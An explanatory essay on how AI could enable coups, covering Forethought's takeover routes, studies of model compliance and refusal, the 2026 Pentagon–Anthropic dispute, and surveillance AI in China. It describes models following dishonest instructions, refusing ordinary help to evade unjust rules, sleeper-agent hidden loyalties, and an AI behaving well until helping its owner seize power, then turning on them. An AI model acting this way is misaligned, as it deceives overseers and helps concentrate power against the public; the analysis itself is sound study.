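A coup is an illegal seizure of state power. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson describes two main types. In a military coup, officers use their troops to overthrow the government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on his power one at a time, for example by filling the courts and parliament with supporters. Davidson's best example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and had become authoritarian by 2020.

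The officers behind a military coup often control only a small part of the army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to avoid killing one another and therefore join whichever side they expect to win. In an army of ten battalions, for example, nine might prefer the existing government, while the tenth captures the main radio station and announces that the whole army has taken power. If each of the other nine hears no objection, it may assume that the rest have accepted the new rulers and stay in its barracks, allowing the plotters to win with a tenth of the army.

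Soldiers' expectations of one another also protect mature democracies from coups. American soldiers, for instance, strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to feel the same, so an officer who planned a coup would expect no one to join.

Plotters who seize power still have to govern. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so widely unpopular that it handed power back. Soldiers alone cannot run a country's hospitals, ports and banks, but rulers with sufficiently capable AI might be able to replace the people who stopped cooperating.

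### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three developments that would make coups easier, one of which is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A human officer who receives an illegal order may consider his conscience, the law and what his colleagues will do, but an AI system could follow the order if its developers had trained it to.

A few people could gain command of armed force without anyone planning it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival power is threatening war. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. Davidson thinks American law might already allow the army to program such robots to obey only the president.

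Another danger is that an AI system could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its users while secretly working for someone else. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. These experiments show that a model can have hidden goals, but not that any company has sold a model with one. A single compromised model could do widespread harm, because developers build many products on the same model and use existing models to help create new ones. A quasi-monopoly would make the danger worse. Forethought points out that a developer far ahead of its competitors could become the army's main supplier and also the only organisation with enough expertise to inspect what it supplied.

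The remaining danger is that only a few people can use the most powerful AI. Developers already have their new models for months before customers do. Anthropic, for example, developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. This delay would matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years did before. The gap between a leader and a competitor four months behind would then be as large as the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-2. Even the three-month lag of today's best open-weight model would then be a huge gap.

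Access to the strongest models could also narrow inside the leading company. Executives might keep these models to themselves for security reasons, while AI replaced the employees who would otherwise have used them. These developments reinforce one another. For instance, if loyal AI systems did all of a company's research, no human employee could notice and report a hidden loyalty.

### What each kind of leader would need

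Forethought describes several ways to turn these advantages into control of a country:

| Route | Who could use it | What would have to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI obeys one person | Head of state or senior officer | Robots that can replace soldiers, and a chain of command that puts one person's orders above the law |
| Military AI has a hidden loyalty | Head of an AI company | Robots that can replace soldiers, built with the company's AI, and inspections that miss the loyalty |
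| Hacking of military AI | Anyone with far better AI than the defenders | Robots that can replace soldiers, and flaws that let an attacker control or disable many of them at once |
| Secret private army | Head of an AI company or government AI project | AI that can design advanced weapons, and factories that can produce them unnoticed |
| Gradual executive coup | Head of state | AI that can replace officials, or political advice far better than opponents can get |

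The head of an AI company has the technology but no lawful armed force. He would have to corrupt or hack the state's autonomous weapons, or build his own. The first two options are possible only after the army has bought such weapons in large numbers. Building a private army doesn't depend on the army's purchases, but it would require factories, materials and testing grounds, which are harder to hide than software.

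A head of state already commands the army, so he has an ordinary reason to ask for robots that follow his orders. He can also begin with the civil service, using AI to draft regulations, read intercepted messages and select people for investigation. That could help him weaken his opponents even if the army remained entirely human. Taking power looks easier for a head of state than for a company, because he needs less new technology and no secret factory. Elected leaders have also dismantled democracies without AI, whereas no company has taken over a modern democracy by force.

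Some of these requirements are closer to being met than others. Forethought described AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. But better software alone does not produce robot soldiers or lead an army to adopt them. Four of the five routes require robot soldiers, their adoption by an army, or large-scale secret production of weapons, while the executive route can start without any of these.

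### Could one company run billions of AI workers?

Forethought argues that AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of human-level AI by 2030. It estimates that one project's AI workforce could be equivalent to 5 million to 50 billion people. It gets this range by dividing the project's computing capacity by the capacity each copy needs, then adjusting for working hours.

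Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Forethought's totals imply that the project has about 10²³ operations per second, so it can run 1 million copies of an AI system if each needs 10¹⁷, or 10 billion if each needs 10¹³. Each copy can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while an average American worker works about 1,800, so each copy does the work of 4.9 people. The total is equivalent to 4.9 million to 49 billion workers, which agrees with Forethought's figures.

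The arithmetic is right, but the highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per copy, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, the workforce would be about 490 million people. A workforce of "billions" is possible on these assumptions only if each copy needs relatively little computing power.

The project would also need the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed, since each H100, introduced in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 700 watts each, they would use 70 gigawatts, more than Britain's peak electricity demand. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, but chips in real data centres rarely reach full speed.

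The calculation also assumes that AI does as much useful thinking per operation as a brain, and that the project uses all its computing power for these workers, leaving none for customers or for training new models. It further assumes that the copies never wait for an experiment or a delivery, and that millions of them can divide the work without getting in each other's way. If copies of one model share a blind spot, adding more copies will not remove it.

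Even so, the argument about exclusive access does not depend on having billions of AI workers. Forethought cites an estimate that about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. The lowest estimate of AI workers, 5 million, would equal a quarter of that workforce, and one leader could assign all of them to a single field, such as weapons design.

However, AI systems in a data centre cannot occupy a radio station without robots to act for them. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and operate, which mass production could reduce to less than $1. At $18, running 10,000 robots all year would cost about $1.6 billion, which a large AI company could easily afford. The larger obstacle is that these robots cannot yet match people at most physical tasks.

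### Do AI systems obey more readily than people?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether AI is more willing than people to follow dishonest instructions. In one task, an agent reported the results of ten die rolls, and higher numbers earned more money. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for agents and recruited 975 others to act as human agents, who earned a bonus for following them. A similar experiment used a tax return, where hiding income meant less money for the Red Cross. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, gives these rates in a summary of the same title:

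| Followed fully dishonest instructions | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax return | 26% | 61% |

Both people and GPT-4 followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. Köbis and colleagues also found that, in the die-roll task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with dishonest instructions 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most. A general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced it less.

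Differences like these matter more when a plan needs many helpers. If a plot needs ten people and each has an independent 42% chance of obeying, all ten will obey about once in 6,000 attempts. If each has a 93% chance, all ten will obey 48% of the time. But neither people nor AI systems decide independently. Soldiers watch one another, and copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so a leader who knew how one copy responded could predict the rest fairly well.

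The study also found that delegating to a machine makes people less honest. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. When they instead used a dial to set a machine's priorities between accuracy and profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy. A leader might similarly tell an AI police force to "keep order" and let it choose the methods, without having to order anything illegal.

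But the stakes were a few cents, and the human agents risked losing only a small bonus if they refused. A soldier who refuses an order may go to prison, so real armies probably get more obedience than 42%. All four models are also old, and developers have since trained newer ones to refuse some requests for help gaining power illegitimately.

Whether an AI agent complies with a request may also depend on its status relative to the agent making it. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI agent made unsafe requests to another. Agents in a lower-status role complied more often than those in a higher-status role. Some requests were as mild as telling a dirty joke, so this is only weak evidence about how an AI would respond to an order to use force.

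### Would current models refuse to help seize power?

In March 2026, Andy Hall tested five leading models on requests that would help an authoritarian government (*The Dictatorship Eval*). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted many of the direct requests, while Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused much less often. But all five were very compliant when Hall gave them ordinary-looking programming tasks inside software projects that openly served authoritarian purposes.

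The programming result is more worrying than the results for direct requests, because someone planning a takeover would not need to reveal the plan. Much of the work would be lawful tasks such as improving a database or planning deliveries. Forethought makes the same point about political work, where some help with a coup looks much like legal lobbying and a pattern may appear only over many conversations.

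Newer models may refuse more. In a later version of Hall's test with 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none, according to Live in the Future's blog post *The Alignment Tax*. The post interprets the high score as a sign that Fable 5 is less useful. Its overall refusal rate does not show how the model handles disguised tasks.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on a broader range of requests. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. They refused 13.8% of the time when the user wanted to take power from an individual and 41.3% when the power belonged to a whole society. Average refusal rates on requests that would shift power ranged from 1% to 35% across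 models.

These requests specified no method and excluded explicitly illegal means, so a model that helped was not necessarily helping with a coup. Many people take power from others legitimately, for example by winning a promotion or an election. The models refused 20.3% of a set of sensitive requests unrelated to power, so the 23.6% refusal rate alone is little evidence of special caution about power grabs. Better evidence is that the refusal rate rose with the size of the group losing power, while the rate for unrelated requests did not.

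Martorell and colleagues also found that models refused more often when the person asking claimed to be an AI agent. This could slow an organisation in which AI systems give each other orders, although an agent could pretend to be human. The experiment measured only the models' first replies, with reasoning before answering switched off. In an early test of eight models, turning reasoning on reduced refusals on average.

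Models could also help a new regime by refusing to help its opponents. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested 18 model versions from seven families on requests to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases, they discussed the reasons against the rule but still declined to help. In a Philosophy of Computing newsletter post, also titled *Blind Refusal* (2026), the researchers add that models were again too deferential when users wanted to evade authoritarian measures like those in Hall's test. An AI that treats every rule as binding might refuse to help start a coup, then obey the new government once it issued its own laws.

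Developers partly address this in the rules they publish for their models. Martorell and colleagues note that Anthropic instructs its models not to help concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI instructs its models not to erode civic participation. In its rules, published in January 2026 as Claude's constitution, Anthropic writes that the need for many people's cooperation has historically been a check on power grabs, and that it wants Claude's refusal to help to provide a similar check.

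Such rules protect against misuse by customers more than misuse by the company itself. Whoever controls a model's training can remove its refusals, and Forethought notes that some employees already use versions with few restrictions. These tests don't show how a model would behave if its owner retrained it to obey, which is the most important case for a coup led by the company's head.

### How much armed force already runs without soldiers?

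No army has replaced its infantry with robots. Weapons that can fire without a human command have existed for decades, but only for narrow purposes. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, now made by Raytheon, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without a person aiming it. The Harpy, a drone from Israel Aerospace Industries, searches for enemy radar and dives into it. Neither weapon could patrol a city or arrest a government minister.

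The war in Ukraine has greatly expanded the use of drones. People still steer most of them, though some can follow a target by themselves for the last stretch if jamming cuts the connection. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade reported an attack near the village of Lyptsi that used only drones and ground robots. Soldiers were still needed to control them, but could do so from a distance, out of danger. Suppliers range from hundreds of Ukrainian firms, many using Chinese parts, to larger companies such as Turkey's Baykar and America's Anduril.

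Armed forces that use remotely controlled drones also depend on whoever controls the connection. After Starshield imposed its speed limits in October 2026, one commander said his strikes had stopped, even though the operators and their drones were still there. A company or government that controls the connection can therefore disable part of an army, but that power does not let it make the drones attack someone else.

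Security robots are even further from replacing police. Knightscope sells unarmed robots that patrol places such as car parks and alert a person when they detect something unusual. Ghost Robotics has supplied four-legged robots to patrol an American air base. These robots reduce the number of guards needed to watch a fence, but people still have to respond to an intruder.

When Forethought wrote, military AI also had little independent authority. It followed instructions, and its human operators were responsible for keeping it within the law. Forethought thought autonomous weapons were not common or independent enough for hackers to stage a coup with them. The routes in its table that depend on robot soldiers therefore could not succeed with the drones now in use, and apply only to a possible future army.

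### Armies, factories and unreliable machines

Armies usually buy equipment slowly and test it for years, which could give officials time to notice a dangerous chain of command. Forethought replies that competition could shorten this process. If one country's AI began designing much better weapons every few months, its rivals might accept risks they would reject in peacetime. Warnings about coups would also sound speculative next to a visible military threat. The war in Ukraine supports part of this reply, since both sides have adopted new drones much faster than armies normally buy equipment. However, an army can adopt thousands of drones quickly and still leave their control divided among many units.

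An army would also automate gradually, so human soldiers could resist the machines. But Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Davidson suggests that 10% of an automated army could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is disturbing because designers might see inaction as the safe choice when a robot receives conflicting orders.

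Singh's theory suggests that a company's private army would be less dangerous than disloyal robots inside the state's army. Soldiers may accept a coup when they believe their colleagues have joined it. If a company's robots surrounded parliament, soldiers would know that the robots were not part of the army, and would have less reason to assume that the army had joined the coup. The company would then have to defeat or frighten the army, which takes far more force than deceiving it.

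Production also limits a private army. Suppose a company secretly made 1,000 armed robots in its first year and doubled production every year, the pace of industrial growth that Forethought expects just after AI can do any human job. It would have 3,000 robots after two years but would need almost seven years to reach 100,000. If production started at 1,000 a month and doubled monthly, the company would reach 100,000 in less than seven months. Forethought argues that AI could design the weapons without human engineers who might alert the authorities, and that a company could convert a factory for ordinary robots. Both would make a build-up harder to detect, but suppliers, neighbours and electricity companies could still notice it.

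Hadshar thinks the fear that AI could turn against its owner may hold some people back from using it to take power, but this fear offers little protection when the AI appears trustworthy. Forethought warns that an AI with its own goals might behave well until it had helped its owner take power, and then act against them.

Even if a leader's robot army obeyed him perfectly, an enemy who found one flaw in it might be able to take control of thousands of machines at once, whereas turning a human army requires persuading or bribing many people. The leader would also need someone to repair and update the machines. If he could not do this himself, he would depend on his AI supplier instead of his soldiers.

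## Do states control the AI companies, or depend on them?

A leader whose army ran on AI would want to be able to rely on the company that supplied it. The state might dominate such companies, so that they obeyed even when it harmed them greatly. The companies might escape the state's control, either by refusing its orders without much harm to themselves or by moving their business out of its reach. Or the two might become partners, with the government protecting a few firms and sharing in the power that their AI brings.

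The American government clashed with Anthropic twice in 2026, first over what the Pentagon could do with the company's models and then over who could use them. The government won the second clash outright. In the first, it imposed heavy penalties and replaced Anthropic with other suppliers, but never got the company to accept its terms.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets by itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's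 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not anticipate how much AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

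At a meeting on 24 February 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop the government and its partners from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats conflicted, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

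At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Just over an hour later, Hegseth barred anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal label followed on 3 March. It normally applies to terrorists, foreign spies and other hostile actors, and Vadum (2026) reports that no American company had received it before. On 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, nevertheless emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

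The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite conclusions, the second in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026):

| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The label under a defence law, plus Trump's and Hegseth's orders | The label under a 2018 procurement law |
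| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No | Yes |

The difference in wording explains part of the split, but the judges also disagreed about what counts as a risk. The majority in Washington noted that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's role in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

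The California court had considered similar incidents and given them little weight. The refusals it examined occurred at a public health agency using the commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix them. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object. Most importantly, Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. According to S&P Global, the government conceded at a hearing that it had no evidence Anthropic could update the model without the government's consent.

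Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting judge in Washington, thought Congress had written the procurement law with hostile states in mind, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The majority's reading could affect many other companies, because if refusing some tasks makes a product a supply chain risk, then almost any AI model with safety training is one.

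On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, because such rehearings are rare. The Pentagon still treats Anthropic as a supply chain risk. When the courts first split in April, MeriTalk explained that the company could not supply the Pentagon but could work for other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

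### Who could compel whom?

The contract gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of the $30 billion in annualized revenue Anthropic reached in the first quarter of 2026. The ban on dealing with contractors was a much bigger threat, because so many large companies sell to the military. Anthropic gave the Washington court evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

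A supplier coerces a customer when it threatens to withdraw its service to control something unrelated to that service, and the same standard applies to customers. The Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, as the California court acknowledged. But Hegseth's ban would also have stopped a defence contractor from using Claude to write advertisements for washing machines, which has nothing to do with the safety of military systems. The ban was therefore coercive, but Anthropic kept its two limits, and the court ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban.

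Anthropic could not compel the Pentagon either. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Leaving Anthropic therefore took around seven months. Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during that time, because the Pentagon ran its own copy. This made Anthropic's position much weaker than SpaceX's in Ukraine. In June a presidential memo also barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or changing a model that troops depend on unless the government approved.

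Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's best model. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the label in court, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. The Pentagon could replace Claude with a similar model, but in April there may have been no good substitute for Mythos in finding software flaws.

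Competition helped the government here. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Having alternatives protects customers from abuse by a supplier, but it also lets a government replace a supplier that objects to abuse by the government.

### Who has the right to decide?

Both sides claimed to be defending democracy. Amodei, unlike the president who commands the armed forces, was not elected. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter crucial technology is an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had once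 told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to their limits. A commander under missile attack would not want to wait for the company to answer.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he claimed that a company may decline to sell its product for a few uses that could undermine democracy. The two limits cover mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which fit that description because both would be useful in an executive coup. A promise to use AI only lawfully offers limited protection, since the government is the first to judge what is lawful, and much of the law is older than the technology.

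Anthropic has a stronger argument against the government's methods than for its own right to set rules. Winning an election does not entitle a president to punish a company for criticising him. But Anthropic's managers do not answer to voters, and another company might set limits that protect only its owner. Congress could settle the matter by writing the two limits into law or by forbidding suppliers to impose them.

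Until then, the strength of the government's claim depends on how many suppliers it has. Because it had several, Anthropic's refusal only delayed the Pentagon by some months. If Anthropic had been the only company with adequate AI, its two limits would have bound the whole country regardless of what voters wanted. A quasi-monopoly's rules would be equally hard to overrule whether they were good or bad.

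### The withdrawal of two models in June

A second, shorter clash began on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners, to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A developer that does not know its users' nationalities can obey such an order only by withdrawing the models from everyone. Anthropic withdrew them until 1 July.

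According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon, one of Anthropic's compute suppliers, reported that someone could get around a model's safeguards. The article criticises the government for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds. It adds that, because of the earlier dispute, nobody could tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked.

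Anthropic had fought the supply chain label in court, but it obeyed this order. A company that loses a government contract can keep doing business while it sues, whereas violating export control law can carry up to 20 years in prison. The order also took effect immediately, so even a quick lawsuit might not have ended before the government relented.

Other developers soon complied without being ordered to. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give a group led by the National Security Agency access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing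 requirement, and Just Security argues that the president could not have created one without authority from Congress.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. A developer may refuse to take part, but it has seen what can happen after a release the government dislikes. Taking part is also a small burden, because the government can often use its 30 days while the company is still testing the model. Under the compliance rule, even a small chance of a forced withdrawal is then enough to make the developer obey.

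The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but has not published it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. A published licensing law would at least let a developer show that it had met the conditions and sue if refused a licence. Under a secret, voluntary scheme, a company can hardly prove that officials treated it worse than a competitor.

The government's power has one large gap. Its framework does not cover open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Washington could force Fable 5 offline because the model ran in data centres subject to American law, but it has no similar way to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro from someone who has already downloaded it.

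### States without a frontier developer

Governments elsewhere have less control over the leading companies. Indian developers lost access to Anthropic's two models overnight in June, although neither they nor their government was involved in the dispute. It made little difference to India whether the American state controlled the company or the company acted alone.

American companies can also avoid foreign taxes. Carvalho describes how an AI company could put its intellectual property in a low-tax country and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it. Suppose the French subsidiary earns $100 million and pays $80 million to an affiliate in a tax haven. At a tax rate of 25%, France collects $5 million instead of $25 million. France would then have few ways to replace the income tax it lost to automation. Carvalho thinks this could destabilise states outside the US and concentrate even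 more wealth inside it.

Some states cannot control the AI companies, but the companies' home governments still have power over them. A foreign government would face the most powerful opposition if American AI companies and the American government wanted the same thing.

### Carvalho's "AI complex"

Carvalho calls such a merger the "AI complex". He thinks governments will be too eager for growth to keep their distance from the industry. US federal debt was about $36 trillion when he wrote, more than 120% of yearly output, and the Treasury expected a further $79.5 trillion of unfunded obligations over 75 years, mostly for pensions and health care. In his scenario, governments intervene in the industry in three ways.

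States would finance AI development, partly so that developers do not turn to foreign governments, which might insist on hosting the data centres. They would restrict competition, because high profits pay for research and because rivals in a close race may neglect safety. They would also guard the companies' secrets. A trained model is a very large table of numbers, so a thief can copy it remotely. If a model could design new weapons, the state would want to protect it as the United States protected the Manhattan Project.

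The goal of beating China could also lead a government to restrict competition. Suppose the same subsidy could raise the best model's score from 90 to 92 or a weaker model's from 50 to 70. Private investors might prefer the weaker developer, which improves more for the money. A government that only cares about having the world's best model would subsidize the leading developer, and do the same the next year.

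The evidence from 2026 partly supports this. Government finance is still small, with the Pentagon's $200 million agreement with Anthropic equal to less than 0.03% of the $755 billion that the five biggest data-centre owners expected to invest that year. Restrictions on competition are also modest. The secret framework may favour large developers with contacts in Washington, but it does not cover the open-weight models that put the most pressure on prices. The security partnership has developed furthest, as an intelligence agency now leads the group that examines new models before release.

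The quarrel with Anthropic may be an early step toward a merger between the state and AI companies, even though it seems to be evidence against one. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. Other developers watching would learn that they make more money by working with the government than by refusing. Supporting the president did not protect the industry either. By late June, companies that had bet heavily on his hands-off approach were shaken by the proposed vetting of their models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

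The American government thus appears to dominate individual AI companies while depending on the industry as a whole. It can punish one company because it can buy from the others. If a single company pulled far ahead, punishing it would mean giving up the best AI and the growth and weapons that came with it. The government could still seize the company or force it to supply its AI, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. But running the company would require the cooperation of engineers who could resign, or of AI systems that the company had trained.

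### China's control over its companies

The Chinese state has more direct power over its technology companies, and they can rarely challenge it in court. In November 2020 regulators halted a share sale of about $34 billion by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech. Regulators fined his other company, Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) the following year, and Ma later gave up control of Ant. State bodies have also bought stakes of around 1% in units of some internet companies, and these stakes can come with a board seat. Since 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering chatbots to the Chinese public.

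Yet China's leaders also need these companies. Investment and share prices fell during the crackdown, and officials later promised to support private technology firms. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met publicly with business leaders, including Ma and the founder of DeepSeek. Xi kept all his powers, but he evidently thought entrepreneurs would be more useful to him if they felt confident rather than afraid.

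On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

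The American order in June stopped foreigners from using a service, whereas the Chinese draft would let foreigners use Chinese services but control the transfer of the technology behind them. This would keep foreign customers dependent on services that run on Chinese companies' computers, and therefore within the Chinese state's reach. But the draft's lenient treatment of open-source models works against that dependence.

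### Do surveillance states and AI companies strengthen each other?

The best quantitative evidence on a merger of state and company also comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether facial recognition helps the Chinese state prevent unrest, and whether the state's purchases help the companies that sell the technology. It compares 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019.

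The economists found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the three months after unrest in their area. An economic slump might cause both protests and a change in police budgets, so they also used the weather to test whether protests led to the purchases. Good weather brings people onto the streets but gives officials no other reason to buy facial recognition, so purchases that follow protests on fine days are probably a response to the protests.

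The economists also used the weather to test whether the technology worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good weather brings ten extra protests to a city with little facial recognition but only six to a similar city with a lot of it. The technology would then appear to prevent four protests. The economists did find that weather that favours protest had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology.

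The companies benefited too. In the two years after winning a government contract for facial recognition, they produced about 49% more software products than before, including more for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Competitors without contracts suffered no detectable harm. Another paper by three of the same economists, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, suggests one reason. Companies developed more commercial software when their contract was with a police force that had many cameras and so could give them more data.

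These results support a loop in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases improve the technology, and better technology prevents unrest. But the economists could not measure the effect on unrest directly, and news reports miss many protests in a country that censors its press. Local governments that bought facial recognition may also have taken other measures against protesters. The study covers one technology in one country, before chatbots arrived. The growth of the contracted companies also does not show that autocracy is especially good for innovation, since military contracts have helped technology companies in democracies too.

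*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a follow-up by the same team, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years when they had unrest at home. They showed no such preference for American AI. Their political institutions tended to deteriorate around the time of these imports, but the imports may not be the cause, since a government that is already becoming more repressive would also want more cameras.

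Neither paper measures whether the state or the companies had more bargaining power. Both gained, but a local police force could choose among many facial-recognition companies, and none of those companies could have refused the state for long.

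## What would neurotechnology add?

Cameras can show the police who went to a protest, but not what people who stayed at home think of the government. Neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or change brain activity, might eventually reveal those opinions. It could also give a supplier a stronger hold over its customers, because they can't quickly replace a device implanted in their skull.

### What the devices can do

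A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain, and software turns them into commands for a computer. Other devices send electricity into the brain or nerves to change how they work. Implants can do either job, and so can wearables:

| | Records | Stimulates |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | Neuralink's N1, which lets paralysed people control a computer | Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease |
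| Wearable | Headbands that pick up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp | Headsets that pass a weak current through the skull |

Stimulating implants are much more common than recording ones. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deep brain stimulation has helped more than 244,000 patients since American regulators first approved it in 1997. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* cites a review that found 67 people in long-term trials of recording implants between 1998 and 2023. A second review, with broader criteria, counted 214.

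Neuralink says it has worked with more than 30 participants. In November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial, the late-stage study whose results could support a request to sell its brain implant. People with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be eligible. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental. Even a successful trial would not guarantee approval.

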